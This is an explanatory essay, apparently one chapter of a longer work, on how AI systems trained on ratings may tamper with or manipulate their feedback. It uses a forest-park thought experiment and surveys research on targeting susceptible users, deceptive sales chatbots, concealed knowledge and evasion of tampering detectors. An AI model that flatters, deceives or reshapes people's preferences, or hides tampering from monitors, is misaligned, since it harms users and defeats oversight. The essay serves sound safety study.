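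In another experiment, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy patients susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those patients and gave the others appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible patients from background information in the prompt, which in the main version described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to target them when the researchers used different clues.

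A simple calculation shows why training would favour this. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, and that good advice gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users, susceptible or not. Encouraging a harmful wish gets one from 90% of susceptible users but only 10% of everyone else. Encouraging everyone would reduce the approval rate from 60% to about 12%, but encouraging only the susceptible users and giving everyone else good advice would raise it to 60.6%. The gain is tiny, but the model isn't penalised for treating people differently.

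Such behaviour is hard to find. When only 2% of users were susceptible, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of them, and the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It also improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model replaced lying with more subtle attempts to talk users out of their trips.

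They also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, to see whether this would make it give good advice again. It almost never did. The model usually justified encouraging a harmful habit by appealing to the user's well-being. A language model can therefore keep an idea of what is good for people after training, but use it to justify whatever behavior was rewarded. However, written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer.

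The greatest weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues admit that the setup for the advice conversations was unrealistic, though they argue that a small minority of real users could plausibly give feedback like that of the simulated therapy patients. The conversations were also very short. In trials with up to ten steps, training became unstable and the models weren't significantly more harmful than in trials with one or two. So these results don't show that training on ratings can produce a model that reshapes someone's wishes over months.

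### What products show so far

Flattery is the only one of these proxies with strong evidence from deployed systems. Williams and colleagues note, however, that researchers don't know how much of a language model's sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from human writing. The GPT-4o episode suggests that user ratings can make sycophancy worse, but OpenAI changed several things at once.

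Wen and colleagues provide good experimental evidence that training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing. This plausibly also happens in products, where developers who check a few answers by hand could be misled like any other evaluator. The evidence that AI systems alter their evaluators to get better ratings is weaker. Studies of people have shown that flattering or relationship-seeking AIs can change users' attitudes, but the models that learned to steer users for better ratings did so with simulated users. The evidence that AI systems forge satisfaction ratings is weaker still, and comes mainly from small models that had direct control of their grades.

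This ranking may partly reflect what chatbots have been able to do. A system that can only send text has many chances to flatter people but few to edit a ratings file. Agents with access to computers have more chances to edit one. The ranking also reflects what is easy to measure. Researchers can find flattery in a single transcript, but to detect whether a system has changed the people who rate it, they would have to follow the same users for months and compare them with similar people who used a different system.

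## Can the AI be aimed at the world instead of the signal?

The forest park AI's reward depends on a file of ratings, so anything that fills the file with fives serves its goal. One fix is to define the goal in terms of the park itself. The AI would then use the ratings, like the data from its cameras and soil sensors, only as evidence about the trees and the visitors. Hibbard worked out a mathematical version of this idea in 2012.

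### Ratings as evidence

Hibbard's answer to the delusion box is a model-based utility function, a goal the agent computes in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then works out how good things are according to that model. Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges from that belief that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film changes his ideas about a make-believe world but not about the dogs.

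Let h be the agent's history of actions and observations. In the first step, the agent scores every candidate model q and keeps the one with the highest value of

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|).

P(h | q) is the probability that the model would produce those observations, given those actions, and |q| is the length of the model in bits, written as a program. Each extra bit halves the score, so a longer model has to explain the history better to score as well. Suppose the park's AI tries rewriting the ratings file and then sees nothing but fives for eleven days. Under a short model in which rewriting does nothing and half of all days score five, the probability of this is 1 in 2,048. Under a model ten bits longer, in which rewriting causes the fives, it is certain. The extra ten bits divide the longer model's score by 1,024, so by the eleventh day it has the higher score, and the AI attributes the fives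 to its own rewriting.

The second step is an average over what the AI can't observe:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z).

Here q₀ is the winning model, and z is one possible history of its hidden states, such as the condition of the roots. The term u(h, z) is how good things would be if that history were true, and the sum covers all possible histories.

Suppose the goal is worth 1 if the forest is healthy and 0 if it is dying, and the AI starts out thinking the two are equally likely. A healthy forest brings high ratings on 90% of days and a dying one on 20%. After a day of honest high ratings, the probability that the forest is healthy is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), so the value of the goal rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. If the AI wrote the ratings itself, they would be high whether or not the forest was healthy, so the probability would stay at 0.5 and the AI would gain nothing. The two days give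 different values because h includes the AI's actions. A goal computed from the ratings alone would have the same value on both days.

Reading honest ratings doesn't raise the value on average either. The ratings will be low on 45% of days, and the drop in value to about 0.11 on those days exactly cancels the expected gain from high ratings. Honest ratings are useful because the AI can act on them, for example by treating the trees sooner. In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent has to predict the next position of a switch that takes a new random value every four steps. It can be right 87.5% of the time by watching the switch, but only half the time if it overwrites its own view of the switch, so it leaves its view alone.

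Hibbard shows this for two very simple environments and admits that he hasn't proved it for any broad class of agents. No known algorithm finds the best model, so a real system would have to use a good one instead. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he adds that the model has to be accurate, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

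An inaccurate model could also make forgery a problem again, since an AI that mistook mannequins for visitors would count their ratings as evidence. Hibbard's old claim that intelligence protects against fakes seems right at least in this case, because when the AI's goal is about the forest, a better model makes it harder to fool.

### Scoring plans with the present goal

An AI with a goal about the forest might still replace that goal with an easier one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains how to remove the incentive to do so. Suppose the AI contains a box that scores outcomes, giving a living forest 0.8 and a dead one 0.1, and could swap it for a box that scores everything at 1. If the AI tries to get high scores from whichever box it has, it will make the swap. If it instead uses its current box to score the predicted outcome of each plan, it will keep the box and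 tend the trees, because swapping the box and neglecting the trees leads to a dead forest, which scores only 0.1.

In 2011, Daniel Dewey called an agent of the second kind an observation-utility maximiser. It evaluates plans by the standards it has before acting. Tomasik and Turner thought many agents would do this anyway. Designers don't have to forbid the swap or punish attempts at it. Demski and Garrabrant were struck by how completely this change removes a problem that many other fixes had failed to solve.

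Hibbard proves a similar result for agents that can rewrite their own decision rules. Such an agent already chooses the best rule as judged by its present goal, so no replacement can be strictly better. He assumes that the agent changes its rule only for a strict improvement, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program. The last assumption is strong for a computer in a park office, which a visitor or another program could hack.

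These arguments are simplest when the goal is fixed. Dewey also wanted agents that start with several candidate goals and learn which is right. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that brings you a sandwich and can fly to your home or your workplace. An agent that learns its goal has to judge each plan partly by what it will have learned about that goal by the end of the plan. That makes sense if it learns honestly, but it could also steer what it learns. If the park's owners haven't decided between rare orchids and common daisies, the AI might phrase its question so that they choose daisies, then get a full score for growing them.

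In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the "easy problem of wireheading" is an AI's incentive to hack whatever supplies its reward. Demski calls it easy because observation-utility agents avoid it. The "hard problem" arises when the goal depends on how much a person likes something. The designers then have to define this liking, and an AI can usually manipulate whatever they define.

### A strawberry, a judge and a button

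Nobody can write a program that defines a living forest, so the owners would probably teach the AI from labelled examples. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, describes the difficulty with this in several articles. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. During training, one person places objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. Each label comes at the end of a chain:

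strawberry → object on the pedestal → what the judge sees → what the judge believes → the button

The designers want the AI to care about the first link, but the training data also fit the later ones. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* points out that the AI might learn that its goal is a certain pattern of pixels, and could then succeed by holding a picture in front of its camera. A goal computed from a model of the world rules this out, because a picture of a strawberry isn't a strawberry on the pedestal. It doesn't rule out a plastic strawberry that fools the judge or a small robot that presses the button, because the judge's belief and the pressed button are also states of the world.

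Mistakes by the judge make the problem worse. In Arbital's example, she slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. A theory about what makes the button go down can explain that label, while a theory about fruit can't. If 1% of labels are wrong, a theory on which the labels mark real strawberries has to treat the errors as noise. Under Hibbard's scoring rule, a theory that predicts the errors perfectly can then be up to about 81 bits longer and still score better over 1,000 labels, or more than 800 bits longer over 10,000. A full model of the judge would take far more bits than that, but an AI that works with people already has a model of people, so the theory may need only a few extra bits to refer to it.

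Even perfect labels wouldn't solve the problem, because the intended goal and a goal defined by the labels would fit them equally well. Demski makes this point about an AI that learns to build bridges from examples. If its goal applies to its model of the physical world, it may well reject a video of a bridge for the right reason, that the plan builds no bridge. But it could also conclude that "building a bridge" means doing whatever people labelled as building a bridge in its training data. That theory is always at least as accurate as the intended one. The designers can't rule it out with a counterexample, because they would have to label the same case both positive and negative. A commenter compares this to an AI that learns the piano in a green room and concludes that playing the piano means playing it in a green room.

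Arbital suggests several defences. A conservative AI would stay close to the methods it saw in training and buy its strawberry from the same supermarket. In the forest park, this would exclude plastic trunks if the training examples contained only ordinary forestry, though it would also exclude a new cure for a tree disease. The AI could also ask whether people meant strawberries or things they take for strawberries. It has to ask in words, because if it tests the question by making a plastic strawberry, the judge will press the button. Demski similarly suggests asking people to classify cases in imaginary worlds with nobody there to label anything. But people would have to understand the AI's descriptions of those worlds, and he thinks explaining its models to them is a large problem in itself.

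Getting feedback about a situation from somewhere else would also help. Demski and Garrabrant describe research by Everitt and others on this approach. If the only evidence about the gate comes from the gate, mannequins there can supply false evidence about themselves. Inspectors who watch the footage at another site might contradict that evidence, so the AI could learn the right goal even if some of its feedback was corrupt.

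A cruder approach is to train the AI not to tamper. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an AI that has to put an apricot on a plate. In stages, it gains new powers that give it easier ways to get its reward without an apricot. At first, an extra signal marks these shortcuts as fake. The trainers then turn off the signal and see whether the AI avoids new shortcuts without it. Yudkowsky comments that an AI might pass this test having learned only not to interfere with its own reward. If somebody else started pressing the reward button, such an AI might not mind, whereas one that wanted apricots would go on providing them.

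In all these examples, the AI gets its concept of a strawberry from the labels. A current language model already has such a concept from training on human writing, so a short instruction might be enough to pick it out. Arbital's argument is also about the best possible classifier of the labels, which ordinary training may never find. The problem therefore looks less severe for familiar objects than it did when Arbital's articles appeared. It remains serious for an AI that keeps learning from its judges' labels while getting better at predicting the judges.

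### When people don't know what they are pointing at

A harder problem is that people care about things they may never observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that human values depend on latent variables, which are features of the world that people infer rather than sense directly. We care whether a smiling person is happy, not just whether their face has the right shape. We may want somebody who went missing ten years ago to have a good life even though we will never find out, as with Parfit's stranger.

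Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what people want by asking them to score pictures of possible worlds. People give low scores to pictures of mass graves, which mostly come from the news, but don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. So the AI concludes that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would help only if they could predict the results of those actions.

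An AI should aim at the real state of the things people care about, not at people's estimates of it. But those things are parts of people's models of the world, which may be wrong. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the things in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

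He is more hopeful about trees. They form a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells you something about the others, so even an alien with a very different view of the world would probably recognise it. It is therefore comparatively easy to point an AI at a goal that mentions living trees. It is harder to do this with wildness. Suppose a visitor wants the AI to protect the untouched forest in a park, but foresters planted that forest three centuries ago. The park has no untouched forest, and the AI can't tell from her instruction whether she would settle for old trees.

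### Finding out what a model knows

An AI that has replaced a forest with plastic probably represents that fact somewhere in its model, even if every camera shows leaves. If its owners could reliably extract that fact, they could use it to reject the plan. The Alignment Research Center discussed this problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, in a 2021 report. Simply training the AI to answer questions runs into the same difficulty as the strawberry labels. Whenever people know the answer, the truth matches what they would believe, so the AI could learn to report either one.

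*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns a version of the problem into four tests for language models. Each case comes with several measurements of whether some desired outcome occurred. In a trusted set of easy cases, the measurements are always right. In a larger untrusted set, there are some cases where all the measurements are positive even though the outcome didn't occur. A detector has to tell these cases from genuine successes without seeing the true answers for the untrusted set.

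| Test | What the detector has to find out | How the measurements can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a simulated vault still holds a diamond after a robber and a protector have run their code | A rock replaces the diamond, and altered code fakes the other readings |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will reach its profit target | The AI plans to deceive an auditor, for example with a fake bank website |
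| Text properties | Whether a text met a condition that triggers certain edits | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | A wrong program passes all the tests shown |

The researchers first trained models to predict the measurements, then looked for information inside them that distinguished real successes from fakes. One technique trains a detector to recognise the model's internal activity in cases where the measurements disagree. For example, if the vault's contents measure as hard as a diamond but don't shine like one, something has probably interfered with the measurements. The hope is that the detector will also recognise tampering that makes every measurement falsely indicate success.

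Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake, so guessing scores 0.5. On the diamond test, four techniques beat the simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a detector trained on the true answers. On the stories, the technique based on disagreements did best but was far from perfect. A simpler detector trained on the trusted cases scored significantly below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes above real successes. The technique based on disagreements beat the baselines on text properties. On function correctness, the new techniques did worse than the baselines.

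Function correctness is the test closest to a problem programmers face, so failure there is discouraging. But the models may have failed partly because they were weak, since they also struggled to predict the measurements. The tests are also limited because Roger and colleagues built the fakes into the data themselves. No AI learned to tamper to earn a reward, and one that did might leave different traces.

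Later research has mostly given a model a secret and tried to extract it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the same researchers and others trained three families of models to use information that they denied having. Models in one family gave answers that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting it continue, which often revealed the secret.

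*Seamless Deception* (2026) tries to detect whether a model is hiding something without finding out what. Its detector, a small language model, compares the suspect model's short stories, on subjects unrelated to the secret, with stories by honest and concealing models. The paper's subtitle reports that larger language models are better at concealing knowledge. If that holds generally, methods that work on small models may not work on larger ones, where they matter most.

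*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026) pointed out that researchers had tested these techniques on models that nobody had built to resist them. An AI rewarded for passing such a test would be under pressure to resist it. The researchers who hid a secret word in a model could also check whether a technique had extracted it, but people couldn't check the answer about a forest if they couldn't judge whether it was real. So the experiments show that models can contain knowledge their answers don't reveal, and that outsiders can sometimes extract it, but they don't show that the park's owners could rely on these methods to expose a well-made plastic forest.

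### When the state of the world is somebody's contentment

Even if engineers solved all these problems and could point an AI at any state of the world, they would still have to choose the state. Hibbard's 2012 paper lists health, wealth and happiness among the properties of people that a model-based goal could refer to. The table applies several possible goals to the forest park.

| What the goal refers to | Rewritten ratings | Drugged fountains | Plastic forest that visitors enjoy |
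|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded ratings | Succeed | Succeed | Succeeds |
| Visitors' contentment | Gain nothing | Succeed | Succeeds |
| Visitors getting what they want | Gain nothing | Succeed if the new wants count | Depends on what they want |
| A living forest | Gain nothing | Gain nothing | Fails |

If the AI's goal is visitors' contentment rather than their recorded ratings, forged signals no longer satisfy it. An accurate model would not attribute contentment to a mannequin, which gives Hibbard an answer to one of Yudkowsky's two examples from 2003. He still has no answer to the other, the euphoria drug, because an AI with a perfect model of people on the drug would count each of them as a success. In a similar example from Demski and Garrabrant, an observation-utility agent might make its job easier by handing out a drug that makes people care only about taking it.

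Scoring plans with the AI's present goal doesn't prevent it from drugging the park's visitors. Hibbard says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can predict, using his model, that he would stop caring about his health and his wife. This protects a decision-maker from changes to its own motives, but drugging the visitors wouldn't change the AI's motives. Its present goal is their contentment, so it would rate the drug as an excellent plan.

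The plastic forest also satisfies the AI's goal, because a goal defined only by visitors' contentment includes nothing about trees. A more accurate model of the trees therefore wouldn't give the AI a reason to reject plastic ones. The goal would have to refer to the forest itself to exclude an artificial one.

The owners could tell the AI to keep the trees alive and the visitors content, and to count a day as good only if it did both. A goal about the forest alone would be worse, because the AI could fence everybody out of the park to protect the roots. But the combined goal still doesn't specify whether the AI may replace the old trees with faster-growing ones, and each further requirement has to come from somebody who already knows what matters about the place. By adding a requirement about the trees, the owners would also overrule any visitor who wanted only shade. If they would rather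 let the visitors decide, the AI has to aim at what visitors want for the forest, and it could again find it easier to change those wants than to satisfy them.

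## Can the AI be aimed at what informed people would approve?

Visitors who give a plastic forest five out of five may not know that it is plastic. If the park's owners want visitors to decide what happens to the forest, they could count only the responses people would give if they knew what they were responding to. This would exclude ratings from mannequins and from visitors the AI had fooled.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives an example in which an operator's preference depends on what the operator knows. The operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or abandon him somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. If the AI reports that the friend is safe either way, a trusting operator may prefer the second result, though most people who knew the truth would not.

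Philosophers had already built theories of well-being around this idea. In his 1986 article *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton imagined Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. On Railton's view, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want him to drink them. The test is what the informed version would want for the actual Lonnie, not for itself. Similarly, the informed version of a visitor to the park would know every path and have no use for signposts, but would want them there for the actual visitor.

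Nobody can telephone Lonnie's informed self, so an AI needs some substitute for him.

### Rating actions before the AI takes them

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that predicts how its human operator would rate each available action "upon reflection", then takes the one with the highest predicted rating.

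An AI that maximises ratings looks for actions that lead to high ratings later, and installing mannequins at the gate would work very well. An approval-directed AI considers what the operator would think of the plan to install them, and the operator would presumably hate it. It doesn't matter that the gate would record perfect scores afterwards.

An AI aimed at its operator's approval can't use a good plan whose merits the operator can't see. In chess, it would play the moves the operator thinks are good, and might lose. Christiano hoped to reduce this problem by having earlier AIs assist the operator, so that the operator's judgement would improve along with the AI.

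The AI still has to learn what the operator approves of, and it may be able to tamper with the feedback it learns from. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the agent draw two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out one and asks its supervisor about the other. Training then adjusts only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

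Suppose the park's supervisor gives tending the trees a score of 0.8 and rigging the feedback 0.1, but rigging adds 5 points to whatever score the AI receives next. If the AI gets feedback on the action it has just taken, it receives 0.8 for tending and 5.1 for rigging, so it learns to rig. If it instead uses decoupled approval and currently rigs half the time, an average of 2.5 points is added to the score of whichever action it asks about, so tending averages 3.3 and rigging 2.6. Tending scores 0.7 higher on average however often the AI rigs the feedback.

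Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and an agent can change it by pushing the blocks. These are the results for one family of algorithms, along with the comparison agents:

| How the agent learns | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
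| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is probably about the accident rate. Most of the improvement came from approval, before any decoupling. The supervisor already considers an action's later effects when rating it, so the agent looks only one step ahead and has no reason to seek out the blocks. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed.

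The approval in these experiments came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, not from people, so the network was much better informed than a real supervisor would be. The mathematical guarantee also holds only if tampering raises the scores of all actions equally. Drugging the supervisor so that he loves everything would meet that condition, but a campaign that teaches him to love lawns would not.

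Suppose he gives the lawn campaign 0.1, and running it adds 5 points only when the AI asks about the campaign. If the AI runs it with probability p, its average score is 0.1 + 5p, which beats tending once p is above 0.14. An AI that rarely tries the campaign will learn to drop it, while one that already runs it a fifth of the time will learn to run it more. Uesato and colleagues also suspect that their method can still work in such cases if these actions are rare enough.

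### Judging advice after the event

People often judge an action better after seeing its results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train shopping chatbots. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks the 8K screen they needed. A judge rates the chatbot only after seeing this outcome. Exaggeration can still win a sale, but it no longer earns a good rating because the judge has seen what the customer got.

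The same language model also acted as customer and judge during training, but 200 people took part in the final test. Each had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask a chatbot about products whose features were hidden.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
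| Usefulness of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing scored 0 for usefulness and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. People who used the first chatbot therefore did slightly worse on average than if they had bought nothing, although they liked it just as much at the time.

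This is good evidence that later feedback can correct misplaced approval, at least when the truth is easy to establish. A shopper soon discovers that a television has the wrong screen, but a visitor to an undetectable plastic forest may never learn that it is plastic, in which case her rating a year later will be as high as it was on the day of her visit. Liang and colleagues distinguish partial hindsight, which reveals some of the outcome, from oracle hindsight, which reveals all the relevant information. Visitors could approve of the plastic forest with partial hindsight and disapprove with oracle hindsight, because only oracle hindsight is certain to reveal the plastic.

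### Treating people's responses as evidence

In an assistance game, the AI tries to do what a person wants but starts out uncertain what that is. It treats the person's choices, ratings and instructions as evidence. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described an early formal version in 2016 and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. As Uesato and colleagues explain, the uncertainty gives the AI a reason to protect the reliability of its sources of feedback and to keep learning from them.

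Suppose a plastic forest would be worth 10 if visitors want only shade and −20 if they want a wild place, and the AI is 80% sure that they want shade. Building at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If the AI asks first and builds only when the answer is shade, the expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8, so a truthful answer adds 4. Drugging visitors before asking would lose that gain, because their answers would show only the effect of the drug.

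The AI has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, building at once is worth 9.7 and asking first is worth 9.9, so the AI won't ask if a survey reduces the payoff by more than 0.2. Skipping the survey is sensible if the AI is right, but an AI that is wrongly 99% sure will cut down the forest without consulting anyone. Uesato and colleagues note that it is hard to get accurate estimates of uncertainty from neural networks.

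The AI also needs to know how people's wants show up in their behaviour. Someone who walks past the old trees might dislike them, or be late for a bus. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a general preference for simpler explanations can't settle such questions, or even rule out the theory that people are trying to get the opposite of what they want. Designers have to supply assumptions about human error, and the AI will misread people wherever those assumptions are wrong.

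### Telling visitors about the plastic

Suppose the owners tell 100 visitors about a planned plastic forest. Seventy don't care what the trees are made of and would each enjoy the new park 1 point more. The other thirty are appalled and would each lose 4 points. The plastic forest would win a vote by 70 to 30, but the total score would fall by 50 points. All 100 visitors are equally well informed, so informing people doesn't settle whether the AI should go by how many approve or by how strongly they feel. If there is only one valley, the AI also can't give each group its own forest.

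If none of the 100 visitors minded, an AI that aimed at informed approval would be right by its own standard to build. People who think the old forest matters regardless of how anyone feels about it would still object, but the owners chose to let visitors decide.

It is also unclear what visitors have to know before they count as informed. One accurate leaflet could explain that the new trees need no water, never drop branches and leave room for wheelchairs, while another could explain that contractors will fell trees older than the nearest town. Even a leaflet with all the facts has to put some of them first, and the way facts are presented can affect what people approve. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die,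 although the figures are equivalent.

Arbital notes that "the operator" and "upon reflection" still need formal definitions. The length of reflection matters too. Christiano thought a few hours of ordinary thinking was a safer standard than a very long time, since prolonged reflection might change what a person cares about. However, a person may need more than a few hours to learn why a bog is interesting.

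Someone other than the AI being judged should make these choices. The AI could meet a requirement to inform people by writing a leaflet that is true but designed to win the most votes for plastic. It would help to let opponents write a leaflet too, and to let visitors question both sides.

Choosing between arguments is harder still. Soares warns that a very capable AI searching for the most persuasive moral arguments might find ones that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. Allowing only valid arguments would not reliably prevent this, because people would have to read an argument to judge its validity, and an invalid one might persuade them that it was valid. Among ordinary people, arguments that convince clever sceptics are often sound. But a powerful search could find unsound arguments that convince them too, much as a search for high ratings finds forests that are rated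 highly but aren't good.

### Optimising a prediction of approval

The AI can't hold a public meeting about every design, so it will usually have to predict what informed visitors would say. Because that prediction has errors, Goodhart's law applies to it too.

The prediction may still be a much better signal than the button at the gate. Suppose true informed approval varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.3, as before, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of the button's 0.4. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, 90% of a winning design's apparent advantage is real, compared with 36% for the button.

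But the owners can at least check the button against what people press. They can check a prediction of informed approval only by informing some people and asking them. Asking a panel about the design the AI finally chooses, before building it, would be a better test than asking about a random sample of designs. The chosen design will be an unusual one, where the prediction is most likely to be wrong. The panel's verdict would then be final, provided the AI hadn't already manipulated its members.

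### Which version of a person should count?

People can be well informed and still have been altered by the AI whose plans they evaluate. Soares considers an AI that builds a model of its operator, infers the operator's preferences from the model, and tries to satisfy them. If the AI can change the operator, it may rate plans highly because they make his preferences easier to satisfy. Designers can't simply forbid it to affect him, because every question it asks him affects him a little.

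When an operator's preferences change, the designers have to decide whether the AI should satisfy the old ones or the new ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight answers in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and find a flaw in every one. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them constantly if he came to believe them.

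A version of the example set in a park shows how the answers differ. Ruth now values a year of well-tended forest at 6 and a year of lawn at −10. The AI could replace the forest with a lawn and run a campaign that changes her tastes after a year, so that she values a year of lawn at 10 and a year of forest at 0.

Suppose the AI adds up how Ruth feels at the time. Over ten years, the forest totals 60. The lawn scores -10 in the first year and 10 in each of the next nine, for a total of 80, so the AI runs the campaign. Over five years, both total 30, and over any shorter period the forest has the higher total.

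| Whose judgement counts | Does the AI run the lawn campaign? | The flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's at each moment | Yes, if it plans more than five years ahead | It pays to change her |
| Ruth's at the end | Yes, at once | Any change she later approves of is allowed |
| Ruth's at the start | No | It locks in tastes she might outgrow |
| The tastes she would have had without the AI | No | The AI can't help her improve on them |
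| Hers at each moment, but the AI must not affect her tastes | No | There may be little it is allowed to do |
| Hers at each moment, but the AI looks only one step ahead | No | It is less capable, and can still use quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One set of tastes that the designers call correct | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version of Ruth must do at least as well as without the AI | No | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

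Carroll and colleagues show that an AI can be led to change someone even by the rule that looks safest, which is to judge by Ruth's tastes at the start. This rule resembles the rigidified theories of value that tie what is good to people's actual attitudes today. Their example, adapted from Parfit, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable.

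The rules that protect Ruth from the campaign also block changes that most people would call learning. Suppose the lawn were a bog and the campaign a course in ecology, with all the numbers unchanged. Ruth dislikes her first year of wet boots, then comes to love the place. Because the numbers are the same, the rules that always reject the lawn also reject the bog, and the two that can favour the bog can also favour the lawn. Designers who choose the correct tastes in advance can tell the cases apart, but only because they have already decided that bogs are worth loving and lawns aren't. Carroll and colleagues also make the general point that the right answer may depend on facts their mathematics leaves out.

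One such fact is how Ruth's tastes changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people say directly which influences on their preferences they accept. Ruth might say today that lessons may change her but drugs and advertising may not. This seems the most promising way to protect her without preventing her from changing. It would clearly exclude the drugged fountains and allow the ecology course, though a documentary paid for by a lawn company would remain a hard case. She could also change her mind later about which influences are acceptable, perhaps because of the AI.

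Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people such as parents and teachers regularly help others in acceptable ways without any theory of how to account for the ways people change. But an AI might be able to test a thousand versions of a lesson on a pupil to find the one that changes her most, which few teachers can do.

### Is satisfying people the wrong aim?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these difficulties come from treating preferences as basic. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and those values can't always be compared on a single scale. A visitor may be unable to say how many extra benches would make up for one ancient oak, and not necessarily because she lacks information. They also object that expected utility theory provides no way to judge which preferences are acceptable.

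One proposal is that an AI should meet standards suited to its social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people it affects. The forest park's AI would then have to do the job of a good park keeper. A human keeper who drugged the fountains would lose the job, however high the visitor ratings were. Ratings would still help identify problems such as dirty toilets.

Kanwal and Tran want designers to look after how people's preferences develop. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identities and lasting values, all of which can change as people use technology. A visitor can want an easy stroll today and also want to be someone who knows the names of trees. An AI that responds only to the first want may gradually weaken the second. Kanwal and Tran therefore ask that changes in people's values be coherent, well grounded in evidence, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection.

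That describes what went wrong with Ruth better than any total of her yearly satisfaction does. But by the end of the campaign Ruth may sincerely endorse her love of lawns on reflection, so identifying the problem depends mostly on the other requirements. Kanwal and Tran also describe alignment as a control problem over people's changing preferences. Krieger's planners would also have controlled preferences, by teaching the public to want cheap environments. Whoever sets the limits on an AI's influence needs some authority to do so.

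A preference theorist can reply that negotiated standards still depend on preferences. People who negotiate a park keeper's duties will argue for the duties they prefer, and if all of them, fully informed, would prefer a different standard, it is hard to see why the AI should keep the old one. On this view, the problem was crude preferences, such as the urge to press five after an ice cream. Ruth's preferences about how she changes and everyone's preferences about how a keeper should behave are also preferences.

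If agreement is what justifies standards, the reply is right about where they get their authority, but it doesn't follow that the AI should maximise people's preferences. A keeper who must not drug visitors has nothing more to gain once the fountains are clean, whereas an AI that maximises predicted approval always has a reason to look for a slightly higher score. So the standard can be useful even if people adopted it only because they preferred it.

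Agreed standards can still change gradually. Even if people now forbid the park's keeper from replacing old trees, their grandchildren may grow up with artificial parks and vote to lift the ban.
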